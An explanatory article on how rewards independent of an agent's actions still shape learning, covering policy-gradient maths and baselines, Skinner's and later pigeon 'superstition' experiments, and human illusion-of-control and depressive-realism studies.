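# Learned behaviour shaped by reward signals the agent cannot control

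## What it means for a reward to be outside the agent's control

A reward is outside an agent's control when it does not depend on what the agent does. In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) acts, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. Normally the reward depends on the action, but even when it does not, it can still change the agent's behaviour.

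Suppose a program can press either of two buttons. Whichever it presses, it earns a point if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The program starts with a 50% chance of pressing each button, and its learning rule makes any press that earned a point more likely in future. It presses left, and the coin lands heads. With a step size of 0.5 (the setting that fixes how far one reward can move the program), the chance of pressing left rises to 62%. It presses left again, the coin lands heads again, and the chance rises to 71%. The program is now more than twice as likely to press left as right, although the buttons are still equally good.

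If we ran a thousand copies of this program, about as many would lean right as left, so the average would show no lean, even though the reward changed this copy. Real learners show similar changes. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, reported that six of eight hungry pigeons developed rituals while being fed at times set by a clock. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that some language models got better at arithmetic while coin flips decided their rewards.

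### Four situations

The agent is whatever chooses, and its actions are the things it can choose. Its policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which it picks an action in a given situation. The button program's policy is two numbers that sum to one. A reward is the number that comes back after an action, and the return is the total of the rewards over a run of actions, such as a game of chess. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

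A reward can escape the agent's control in four ways, with different consequences for what the agent learns.

A reward can be wholly independent of the action, meaning that neither its probability nor its size depends on what the agent does in its current situation. The coin behind the two buttons is like this, and so is a feeder on a timer. The coin is also a random reward, a narrower category in which chance alone decides the reward, regardless of the situation, the action or the past. Mao and colleagues give each response of a language model its own fair coin flip, so right and wrong answers have the same chance of being rewarded. They distinguish this from rewarding the model for wrong answers. That reward still carries information about correctness, because someone has to check an answer to know that it is wrong.

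A reward can also be the sum of a part the agent controls and a part it does not. A shopkeeper's takings, for example, depend on both her prices and the weather. The part due to the weather is an exogenous reward, because it is determined by processes in the environment that she cannot influence.

A noisy reward can also be informative. Suppose a verifier, a program or model that checks answers and issues the reward, is right 80% of the time. Any single reward may be a mistake, but correct answers are rewarded 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and the difference becomes clear with enough samples.

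Finally, the reward can depend on the action but arrive only after the agent has taken several other actions. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) describes a simple case in which a controller pushes an object along a line and receives a reward that depends only on the object's position. A push changes the velocity at the next step and the position only at the step after that, so it does not affect the rewards that arrive in the meantime. A delayed reward therefore usually follows some rewards that the action did not affect, and a learner that uses the total return credits the action with those too.

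### Contingency and contiguity

Psychologists have a measure of how much an action matters to an outcome. The contingency between them is

P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action).

It runs from +1, where the outcome comes only and always with the action, down to −1, where the action reliably prevents it. Here is a made-up record of 100 occasions:

| | Outcome follows | No outcome |
|---|---|---|
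| Agent acts | 60 | 20 |
| Agent does not act | 15 | 5 |

The outcome follows 60 of the 80 actions (75%) and 15 of the 20 occasions without an action (also 75%). The contingency is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so the action makes no difference to the probability of the outcome.

In the same record, the outcome came 75 times, and the agent had just acted on 60 of those occasions because it acts a lot. This closeness in time is called contiguity, and it exists whether or not the action caused the outcome. Skinner thought conditioning needed only contiguity. He wrote that calling a reward contingent on a response may mean only "that it follows the response".

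People can judge quite accurately how much an outcome depends on their actions, at least when asked. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* (Msetfi, Wade and Murphy, 2013) describes an experiment by Wasserman and colleagues in which participants rated the strength of a causal relationship in 25 conditions. Their ratings correlated with the true contingency at 0.97 and were weakest where it was zero, even though actions and outcomes often coincided there too. But a delay before the outcome can weaken these judgements. In another experiment the paper describes, the contingency was a strong 0.75, yet a two-second delay was enough to lower people's ratings, and with more than four seconds they saw no causal connection. One possible reason is that participants don't match a late outcome to the action that produced it, and so count that action as having had no effect.

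In the button program, rewards come immediately after a press but are equally likely whether the agent presses left or right, so contiguity is perfect and contingency is zero. A late reward can have perfect contingency despite its poor contiguity. The 80% verifier rewards correct answers with probability 0.80 and incorrect ones with probability 0.20, so the contingency between a correct answer and a reward is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, with almost no delay.

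When part of the reward is independent of the agent's actions, its effect on the agent's control depends on what the learner registers. Suppose a lever delivers a food pellet on 75% of presses and there is no other food, so the contingency is 0.75. An experimenter then adds a free pellet on 60% of occasions, whether or not the animal presses. The animal now gets at least one pellet on 90% of occasions when it presses and 60% when it does not, so the contingency drops to 0.30. But the average number of pellets is 1.35 with a press and 0.60 without, so the gap is still 0.75, with more noise around it. An animal that notices only whether food came has less reason to press than before, while a learner that adds up its rewards has just as much. Psychologists call adding free outcomes contingency degradation. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following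 Contingency Degradation* uses it to test for goal-directed behaviour, on the reasoning that an agent that acts for the sake of the outcome should stop responding once the action no longer helps.

### Why the average effect is zero

The button program's learning rule is a policy gradient, a training method that makes each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, R for the reward and α for the step size. After each action the rule changes the policy's parameters by

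α · R · ∇log π(a).

The gradient ∇log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the action just taken. A large reward produces a long step in that direction, and a negative reward produces a step the other way. When the agent takes several actions in a row, the return usually replaces R, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one lucky episode can then raise the probability of many actions at once.

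Suppose the reward is independent of the action. The average step, over everything the agent might have done and every reward it might have received, is then proportional to

A reward R is outside the agent's control when its distribution does not depend on the agent's action a. In that case, the expected policy-gradient update for a policy π is zero. Because R and a are independent, E[R ∇log π(a)] = E[R] · E[∇log π(a)], and the second factor is Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

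The second line uses the independence of the two factors to split the average of their product into a product of averages. The fourth line uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π/π. The rest follows because the probabilities sum to one however the parameters change, so any increase in one action's probability is offset by decreases in the others. The expected effect on the policy is therefore the same whether the average reward E[R] is zero or a million points per action.

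Two easily missed assumptions are that the agent draws its actions from the same policy it is updating, and that the update uses the reward as it stands, without adjustments that treat some actions differently from others.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, uses the same identity to deal with rewards that arrived before an action, which the action cannot have caused. Crediting the action with these rewards adds terms that average zero but still vary, so they make the gradient estimate noisier without biasing it. The usual remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that came after it.

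### What a single update does

No agent ever takes the average step. It takes one particular step, after one particular action and reward. Give the button program two preferences, h for left and k for right, both starting at zero, and let

π(left) = eʰ / (eʰ + eᵏ).

This is the usual way of turning preferences into probabilities, and here it gives 0.50. Under this formula, the policy gradient raises the preference for the chosen button by α · R · (1 − its probability) and lowers the other by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward of 1, pressing left moves h to 0.25 and k to −0.25, which raises π(left) to 0.62. If the program presses right instead, π(left) falls to 0.38. The two outcomes are equally likely and average 0.50, as the derivation requires, but either one changes the program's probabilities.

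The standard way to calm this down is a baseline, a reference reward that the learner subtracts before the update. What remains is the advantage. The baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action, and by the derivation above it then leaves the average step unchanged. If the buttons paid exactly one point every time, a baseline of 1 would make every advantage zero and the program would never move. A coin flip is different. Its average is 0.5, and subtracting that leaves an advantage of +0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. Starting from 0.50, one update takes π(left) to:

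| Press and coin | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Left, tails | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Right, heads | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Right, tails | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Both columns average 0.50. The baseline roughly halves the variance of the step but cannot remove the rest, because a reference value fixed before the coin lands cannot cancel the randomness of the outcome.

Removing a constant reward is still worthwhile, even if its average effect is zero. If every press earned ten extra points, so that heads earned 11 and tails earned 10, a single press of left without a baseline would raise the program's probability of pressing left from 50% to over 99%. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 restores the right-hand column exactly.

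*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* also explains how the baseline relates to contingency in animal learning. Outcomes that come without the action teach the learner to expect them from the surroundings, and this expectation is the baseline. In the record of 100 occasions, the baseline from the surroundings alone is 0.75. Each of the 60 outcomes that followed an action exceeds it by 0.25 and each of the 20 actions without an outcome falls short by 0.75, so the total is 15 − 15 = 0.

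A baseline affects more than variance. In the left-hand column of the table, no press becomes less likely after it happens. Tails leaves the policy unchanged, and heads strengthens whatever the program did. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this tendency committal behaviour. With a low baseline, the sampled action becomes more likely regardless of its quality, so the agent samples it again. The paper compares a low and a high baseline that give the same average step and the same variance. With the low one, policies quickly put nearly all their probability on one action, sometimes the wrong one, while with the high one the probability stayed spread out for longer.

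Average behaviour can change even when the average parameter update is zero, because probabilities are a curved function of the parameters. If the program that presses left 62.2% of the time earns one point for every press, with no baseline, its next update raises that probability to 71% after a left press and lowers it to 47% after a right press. Weighted by how often it presses each button, the average is 61.7%, slightly lower than before. Mao and colleagues give a general formula for smooth measures of behaviour. The expected change is about half the squared step size times a term that combines the measure's curvature with the covariance of the updates, and it can have either sign. They also prove that this covariance depends on the model and its prompts even when the reward is a pure coin flip. The effect is small in the button example, but the formula does not guarantee that it always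 will be.

A reward's independence from the action does not determine whether or how a particular learner's behaviour will change. One has to check whether any change appears across many learners or only in one, and whether it comes from drift (change caused by chance in the updates) or from a push by the learning rule itself. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues set up a choice between two equally good options and found that GRPO, a method common in training language models, favoured whichever option was likelier at the start, while the plain policy gradient had no such tendency. The change may also not last, since the next few chance outcomes can reverse the effect of the last few, unless the agent has nearly stopped trying the alternative by then.

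## Pigeons fed on a timer

Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight to keep them hungry, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper into reach and held it there for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight pigeons developed a clear habit. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. These habits were so definite that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them, and a bird typically repeated its movement five or six times between meals. The other two pigeons showed no clear habit. Skinner had seen none of the habits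 at any noticeable strength before the timed feeding began.

### The accidental loop

Skinner argued that food reinforces whatever the bird happens to be doing when the food arrives, so the bird does it more often. The bird is then more likely to be doing the same thing when the next meal comes, which strengthens the habit again. Extinction works against this by weakening the habit each time it is not followed by food. The habit takes hold if food strengthens it faster than extinction weakens it.

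A toy model (not Skinner's own) makes the race easier to see. Let q be the chance that the bird is making a particular movement when the food comes. If it is, q rises by a(1 − q). If it isn't, q falls by bq. The average change per meal is then

q · a(1 − q) − (1 − q) · bq = (a − b) · q(1 − q).

If a is larger than b, the movement tends to become more common, and its growth speeds up at first. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a movement that fills 10% of the bird's time gains 1.35 percentage points per meal on average, and one that fills 50% gains 3.75. But a single meal that coincides with the first movement raises it from 10% to 28%, while a meal that doesn't lowers it only to 9.5%. An early coincidence can therefore give one movement a large lead over others that were just as common. If b is larger than a, no habit lasts. If the two are equal, the average change is zero, as it was for the button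 program, and the bird's behaviour shifts only by chance.

This is why the length of the interval matters. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so. He reasoned that a longer wait leaves room for more unrewarded movements, which in the toy model means a larger b, and also gives the bird time to wander. He wrote that a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew would show much the same posture near the hopper, while a hundred taken after ten seconds would show the bird all over the cage. Two meals close together are therefore more likely to follow the same movement.

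Once a habit existed, though, it survived much longer gaps between meals. Skinner stretched one bird's interval to two minutes and saw no sign that its habit was weakening. He watched another bird for many hours at one meal a minute, and its habit slowly changed. It began as a sharp turn of the head to the left, then the whole body turned too, and eventually the bird made a clear hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner put this bird on a drum that registered each step. After a meal it waited 10 to 20 seconds, then hopped rapidly until the next one.

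When he switched the clock off, the bird made more than 10,000 further responses before it nearly stopped. When he restarted the clock, the hopping came back. He then extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the clock again, but the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hopping never returned. We would expect this if the habit forms by coincidence, since a new run of coincidences should often produce a different habit.

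Skinner acknowledged that pigeons behave fairly uniformly after eating, so a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards the few movements that are common 15 seconds after a meal. Some movements are therefore more likely to be rewarded than others, even though the timer runs regardless of what the bird does. Later experimenters asked how much of this selection was due to chance.

### Different habits or the same one?

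If accidental pairings create the habits, different birds should develop different ones. The main rival explanation is that regular food elicits movements the species already has for finding and eating food. In that case, all pigeons in the same cage should do roughly the same thing. Skinner's data could not settle this. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, point out that he described almost everything from casual observation and published only one quantitative record, of the hopping bird.

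Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, watched much more closely. They gave four pigeons grain regardless of what the birds did, every 12 seconds under one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds under another. They ran 72 to 137 daily sessions in all. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, and the experimenters calculated how often each kind occurred in each second after a meal.

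The behaviour fell into two groups. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall that held the feeder, and the mix varied from bird to bird. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities. Later in the interval, each bird switched to a single behaviour and continued it until the food came. They called this the terminal response. On the 12-second schedule, the terminal response began about six to eight seconds after a meal, and all four pigeons pecked at the feeder wall.

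The way the pecking began is hard to reconcile with Skinner's loop. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. They were also most often doing this when food arrived, so by Skinner's account it should have become the habit. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier one, so its pecking had never coincided with food before the switch.

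The pecking also followed the timing of the food. On the irregular schedule, no gap between meals fell between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds had at least 8 more seconds to wait. Two of the pigeons pecked slightly less around then, and one of them briefly went back to circling. In another condition, the birds had to peck a lighted disc, or key, before they got food, and this hardly changed the pattern.

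Staddon and Simmelhag compared this with Pavlov's conditioning, in which a signal that reliably comes before food starts to produce the same reaction as the food. Food makes a pigeon peck, so if the time since the last meal acted as a signal, it would come to make the bird peck too. Experiments on autoshaping made this plausible. In autoshaping, an experimenter lights a key for a few seconds and then gives food, whether or not the bird has touched the key. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, Brown and Jenkins tried this on 70 pigeons, and 68 of them pecked the key within 160 trials. Williams and Williams later found that pigeons kept pecking even when each peck cancelled the food, which accidental reward cannot explain because the pecks prevented the reward.

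Still, Staddon and Simmelhag did not think Pavlovian substitution covered every case, and the next large study gave more reason for doubt. *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reported nine experiments, most with four pigeons each. Food came at Skinner's 15-second interval, in a cage large enough for the birds to move away from the feeder. In the first experiment the birds tended to circle away after eating, then came back to the feeder wall and stayed there until the next meal, stepping from side to side, bobbing and swinging their heads, bumping the wall with their breasts and scratching at it. This routine appeared within the first two sessions, and none of these birds pecked the wall.

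The birds behaved alike, which was already evidence against accidental reinforcement. Timberlake and Lucas also tried to change the routine in ways that should have worked if coincidences were maintaining it.

| What the experimenters did | What accidental pairing predicts | What the pigeons did |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded two birds for pecking the wall and two for turning, then switched to free food | The trained movement has a head start and survives | It declined rapidly, and behaviour directed at the feeder wall emerged |
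| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted the clock | Each bird may pick up a new habit | They resumed the routine at the wall |
| Made food depend on staying near the feeder | The routine becomes much stronger | It showed no marked or consistent increase |
| Withheld food from birds that went near the feeder wall | The routine fades or never forms | All four developed it at first; one kept it up, and three gradually did less of it |

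The result in the last row does not fully support either side. Withholding food reduced the routine in three birds, so consequences mattered. But one of them began standing nearly still to the side of the feeder, while the other two circled more and bobbed toward the middle of the cage. Timberlake and Lucas had already seen all these movements in birds that got free food, so a pigeon that lost one part of its feeding behaviour seemed to switch to another.

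They also doubted Staddon and Simmelhag's account, because their own birds rarely pecked. They had to use another breed or run many more sessions to get any pecking, and even after 50 sessions only two of four birds pecked regularly, on about a fifth of the occasions sampled. They proposed instead that timed food brings out a wider set of food-seeking behaviours, and that the surroundings help determine which ones appear. In the last experiment they moved the feeder to the middle of the floor. Two of the four pigeons now circled it with their heads down, much as pigeons do when they look for scattered grain. The other two still directed some of their stepping and bobbing at a wall, and the researchers could not say what purpose that served.

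Comparisons between species fit this proposal. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe work in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons on a free-food schedule. Chickens on the same schedule did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, which is how their wild counterparts forage.

Skinner may have reported such varied habits because of how and when he watched his birds. Nearly all the movements he listed appear in the routine that Timberlake and Lucas saw. Their birds also varied, some scratching more and others swinging their necks more. An observer who noted each bird's most striking movement could easily have recorded six different habits where a systematic count would have found one routine with variations. Skinner also probably watched early in training, when behaviour may vary more.

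Food may bring out the routine, and coincidences may then shape each bird's version of it. If so, the birds should grow less alike over time. Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that the birds grew more alike, but admitted they could not test this precisely.

Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, found that past rewards affect later behaviour more than the first row of the table suggests. They used cameras to track the heads of three pigeons. When free food came every 15 seconds, all three moved back and forth along the feeder wall. The experimenters then made food depend on raising the head into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the cage, which they had not seen any of the birds do. After that they returned to free food for 20 to 33 sessions.

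The birds only partly went back to their old routine. After each meal they tended to head toward where the sphere had been, then returned to the feeder wall several seconds before the next meal. Two birds did this consistently and the third less so. The once useful movement had survived early in the interval, well before the next meal, while the shared routine had taken over the part just before the food. A simple version of the loop would predict the reverse, since each meal should strengthen the last movement before it. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the two movements may have formed a chain, with the food at the end maintaining the whole sequence.

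Most of these experiments used three or four birds, so the details are uncertain, but the common routine appeared repeatedly. The elicited account therefore explains the main features of the behaviour better than Skinner's does. On that account, the pigeons also differ from the button program, whose biases cancel out over many copies. Most of a thousand pigeons would end up at the feeder wall. Their average behaviour changes even though the food does not depend on it, because the birds start with strong tendencies of their own.

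### What happens to an action that once earned food

Accidental pairings of an action with a reward might be better at maintaining the action than creating it. In *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) gave untrained pigeons grain for their first three pecks at a key. After that, the grain came regardless of what they did, on various schedules over about 50 sessions, and the pigeons kept pecking throughout. Neuringer concluded that superstitions are common in pigeons.

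Three rewards are very few compared with 50 sessions, but the loop offers a simple explanation. The rewards make pecking frequent, so a peck often happens to come shortly before free food, and that food keeps pecking frequent.

Autoshaping shows, however, that pigeons can come to peck a key without accidental rewards. Ingvarsson and Fernandez raise this objection to Neuringer's study and some similar ones, which used coloured or flashing lights during training. A bird that has come to associate a light with food may peck for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs comparison birds that see the same lights and get the same free food but have never earned any by pecking. If they peck as much as the others, the three earned rewards don't explain the pecking.

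FORRT's *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one replication of Neuringer's experiment, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989, and classes it as successful. As in the original, the birds first earned three rewards by pecking, and free food then maintained the pecking. In Neuringer's procedure, each peck also produced a flash of light, which might have become rewarding in itself. The 1989 experiment left out the flash and the birds still pecked, so the flash was not necessary. However, the key itself could still have become a signal for food.

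The replication also found that free food rarely, if ever, arrived at the same moment as a peck, which complicates Skinner's explanation. If accidental pairings kept the birds pecking, they must have worked across a delay, and the explanation then needs a limit on how long a delay still counts as a pairing.

Other experimenters trained pigeons for longer and saw less persistence. In many of the studies that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, pecking dropped once the food became free, often to nearly nothing. One team matched the timing of the free food to that of the earned food, at intervals from 5 to 240 seconds, and pecking still fell. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that such persistence is rare and fleeting, while Eldridge and colleagues say of the same literature that the trained behaviour typically continues at a reduced level. Pecking usually falls once food no longer depends on it,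 and the dispute is over how much remains and why.

Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, showed two pigeons a small dot of light that moved along a wall, and gave them food whenever it reached the end. The birds pecked the dot at about 250 and 450 pecks a minute, although they did not have to peck it to get the food. The experimenters then presented the dot and the food independently of each other, at the same average rate as before. Pecking fell to between 5 and 15 a minute, but this does not mean that the birds had lost the tendency to peck.

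Next they stopped the food and showed only the dot. For about 15 minutes nothing happened. Then both birds began pecking rapidly again, averaging 158 and 188 pecks a minute over the session. The rate declined in later sessions.

Epstein and Skinner ran two further experiments with three new birds each. The first gave weaker results. Pecking clearly returned in one pigeon, possibly returned in another and did not return in the third. These birds had already seen the dot many times without food, which may have reduced the effect. The second experiment left out this earlier exposure. Two birds resumed pecking, at session averages of 98.5 and 85.5 pecks a minute, and the third pecked somewhat more than before.

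In the weaker experiment, before the dot had ever been paired with food, the experimenters gave the birds free food for 15 sessions and then withdrew it. None of the birds pecked the dot when it appeared. So losing free food is not enough to make a pigeon peck, and the effect seems to require a history of pecking at that dot. Epstein and Skinner did not settle on a mechanism, but they concluded that free food greatly reduces a behaviour without extinguishing it in the usual sense. The bird may still peck when conditions change, even after its rate has fallen to 5 pecks a minute and the learning appears to be gone.

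### Can a pigeon tell what it caused?

Pigeons may behave superstitiously because they can't tell whether their own behaviour brought the food. In 1978 Killeen tested whether they can. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, describe his procedure and repeat it with some changes.

Killeen's pigeons pecked a lighted key in the centre of a panel. Sometimes a peck turned the light off, and sometimes the light went off by itself. Either way, two side keys then lit up. A peck on the right key could earn food if the bird had turned the light off, and a peck on the left key could if it had not. The bird was in effect reporting whether it had turned off the light, and it was right on 80–90% of trials.

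Killeen analysed these answers as a problem of signal detection, which separates two reasons for a wrong answer. Detectability is how well the bird's answers distinguish the events it caused from those it did not. Bias is its tendency to prefer one answer whatever happened. Gomes-Ng and colleagues measure them with two numbers. For detectability they take the ratio of correct to wrong answers on caused events, multiply it by the same ratio on uncaused events, and take half the logarithm:

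log d = ½ log [(correct / wrong when caused) × (correct / wrong when uncaused)].

For bias they do the same with the ratio of "I did it" to "I didn't" answers:

log b = ½ log [("did" / "didn't" when caused) × ("did" / "didn't" when uncaused)].

Zero on the first measure means that the bird is guessing, and zero on the second that it favours neither answer. Here are three invented pigeons, each with 100 events of either kind, using logarithms to base 10:

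| | "I did it" when it did | "I did it" when it didn't | log d | log b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pigeon | 90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Pigeon that cannot tell | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Pigeon that can tell but prefers "I did it" | 98 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last pigeon claims to have caused half of the events it had nothing to do with, yet it distinguishes the two kinds of event nearly as well as the accurate pigeon. It would look superstitious to anyone who counted only its false claims. Killeen thought superstition was generally of this sort, and he had some reason to, because his birds gave one of the two answers more often when he rewarded it with more food.

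Such a bias can be sensible. Suppose a correct "I did it" earns three times as much food as a correct "I didn't", and wrong answers earn nothing. If p is the probability that the bird caused the event, the bird earns more on average by answering "I did it" whenever 3p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 25%. A bird that follows this rule will often claim events it probably did not cause, and will eat more than a bird that always gives the more likely answer.

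The pigeons seem to have used timing to judge whether they had turned the light off. The shorter the gap between a bird's last peck and the light going off, the more likely it was to answer "I did it". Timing is a reasonable clue, since a peck that works turns the light off immediately, but it misleads the bird when the light happens to go off just after a peck that did nothing.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues tested six pigeons with three kinds of event. The centre light went off alone, with three seconds of food, or with three seconds of darkness in the cage. The pigeons were fairly accurate when only the light went off, less so after darkness, and close to chance after food. Accuracy after food stayed low despite extra training, including sessions in which only the correct side key lit up. With so few birds, only the differences between the light-only condition and two of the three food conditions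 were statistically reliable.

The six pigeons showed no general preference for "I did it". All of them favoured the right-hand key, perhaps because the perches made it easier to reach, and that key meant "I did it" for three birds and the opposite for the other three. Gomes-Ng and colleagues take this as support for Killeen's view that pigeons claim an event they did not cause only when something else, such as a bigger reward or a convenient key, makes them favour that answer.

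That conclusion holds up better for lights than for food, which was the event in Skinner's experiment and which the pigeons could hardly classify. Their lack of a preference for "I did it" counts against the idea that they habitually credit themselves with causing their meals, but it does not show that they know when they haven't. Skinner's loop does not depend on what they believe, because it requires only that food strengthen whatever behaviour came before it.

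The test also does not show at what point the birds go wrong after food. The side keys lit up immediately when the light was the only event, but three seconds later after food or darkness, and such a delay usually makes remembering harder. The delay cannot fully explain the errors, because accuracy was lower after food than after an equally long period of darkness. Killeen and Smith had earlier suggested that food makes the bird forget what came before it more quickly. Gomes-Ng and colleagues prefer a simpler possibility, that a pigeon may keep track of its answer by turning toward the correct key while it waits, but has to turn away to eat.

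## People and animals facing outcomes they cannot change

People can also develop rituals when rewards arrive regardless of what they do, though most seem not to. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students in a booth with three large levers and a counter. A point appeared on the counter, with a red lamp and a short buzz, every 30 or 60 seconds on average, at regular intervals for some students and irregular intervals for others. Three coloured signals also came and went, with no consistent relation to the points or to what the students did. Nobody asked the students to do anything in particular.

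Three of the 20 students developed a lasting ritual. One made a few short pulls on a lever, then long ones. Another touched many things in the booth. The third showed what Ono called sensory superstition, in which a person responds differently to signals unrelated to the reward. Most of the other students showed no consistent habit.

That is a far smaller share than among Skinner's pigeons, but the students' points came at least twice as far apart as the pigeons' food, and Skinner had also found longer intervals less effective. A point on a counter probably matters less to a student than grain does to a hungry pigeon.

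Some evidence suggests that accidental timing affects people too. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Catania and Cutts in which presses on one button earned rewards at intervals averaging 30 seconds, while presses on a second button earned nothing. Most people pressed both. The experimenters then added a delay, so that a press could not earn a reward immediately after a switch between buttons, and people stopped pressing the useless one. We would expect this if rewards that closely followed useless presses had kept people pressing that button. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that the rule change could have affected behaviour in other ways.

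Experiments with people also raise a problem that doesn't arise with pigeons. A student who gets a point after two short pulls may come to believe that short pulls work and act on that belief. The belief then produces the ritual, without Skinner's loop of repeated accidental rewards.

### How much control people think they have

Many experiments ask people how much control they have. Alloy and Abramson (1979) gave depressed and nondepressed students a button and a green light. On each trial, a student either pressed the button or left it alone, and the light either came on or stayed off. The student then estimated how much the light depended on the button. The button's actual control over the light differed from problem to problem.

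The depressed students judged their control accurately in all four experiments. The nondepressed students overestimated theirs when they had no control over the light but it came on often or they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when they had some but the outcome was unwelcome.

When people overestimate their control over an outcome, psychologists call it an illusion of control. The overestimate is larger when the outcome occurs more often, which is called the outcome-density effect. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* gives an example in which a person presses one of two keys to try to make a happy face appear instead of a sad one. The happy face is equally likely whichever key the person presses, so the contingency is zero. People still report having some control if the happy face appears 75% of the time,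 but little or none if it appears 25% of the time.

Feeling in control can influence what people do afterwards. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade and when others outperform us*, the experimenters varied how often a light bulb lit up, and people felt more in control of it when it lit up more often. In the first experiment, those who felt more in control persisted longer at a later task whose rewards were shrinking. The experimenters set how often the bulb lit up but only measured how much control people felt, so the evidence that the light's frequency causes the feeling is stronger than the evidence that the feeling causes persistence.

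Depressive realism, the idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately, has held up less well. Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tried to replicate it with two samples. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the first sample, and symptoms predicted no particular bias in the second. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* quotes a critic who objected that the team had recreated only the second of the four 1979 experiments, the one with the least robust findings. She added that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions.

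Her second point has some support. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* tested students with and without low mood, and found the effect only when they had to choose between a "pressing" option and a "not pressing" option. But *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients were consistently more negative than other people, and no more likely to reason correctly about their control. They sometimes looked more accurate when they had no control, but largely because they applied the wrong rule to poorer information.

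Someone who always answers "no control" will be right whenever their actions have no effect on the outcome. Pessimism alone does not explain the 1979 result, because the depressed students were also accurate when they had some control. Still, the later studies give little reason to think that depressed people are generally better at judging how much control they have.

### Why constant action hides the lack of control

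In the experiment by Wasserman and colleagues described earlier, people's ratings followed the true contingency almost perfectly. Matute (1996), in *Illusion of Control*, suspected that this accuracy depends on how often people act. She gave two groups outcomes that did not depend on their responses, and told one group to obtain the outcome and the other to behave scientifically and find out how much control was possible.

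The people trying to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control, while those investigating it responded about half the time and judged their control accurately.

To see why this might happen, suppose an outcome occurs 80% of the time whatever a person does. Here are three invented people, each with 100 opportunities to act:

| | Acts, outcome | Acts, no outcome | Doesn't act, outcome | Doesn't act, no outcome |
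|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts 95 times | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Acts 50 times | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The third person saw the outcome after 40 of 50 actions and on 40 of 50 occasions without an action. Both rates are 80%, so the contingency is zero. The first person can calculate only the rate with the action, because she has seen success follow her action 80 times but has never seen what happens without it. If she assumes that the outcome would never have occurred without her action, she will estimate a contingency of 0.80 − 0 = 0.80.

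The second person has some evidence of what happens without the action, but only from five occasions. The table shows the average result, and five real occasions could easily turn out differently. There is a 26% chance that the outcome would occur on three or fewer of them, which would make the action look helpful by about 0.20 or more. There is also a 33% chance that it would occur on all five, which would make the action look harmful by about 0.20. Too little evidence therefore explains why someone might misjudge their control, but not why people so often overestimate it. They might be assuming that the outcome would not occur unless they acted, or giving too much weight to the many times their action and the outcome coincided.

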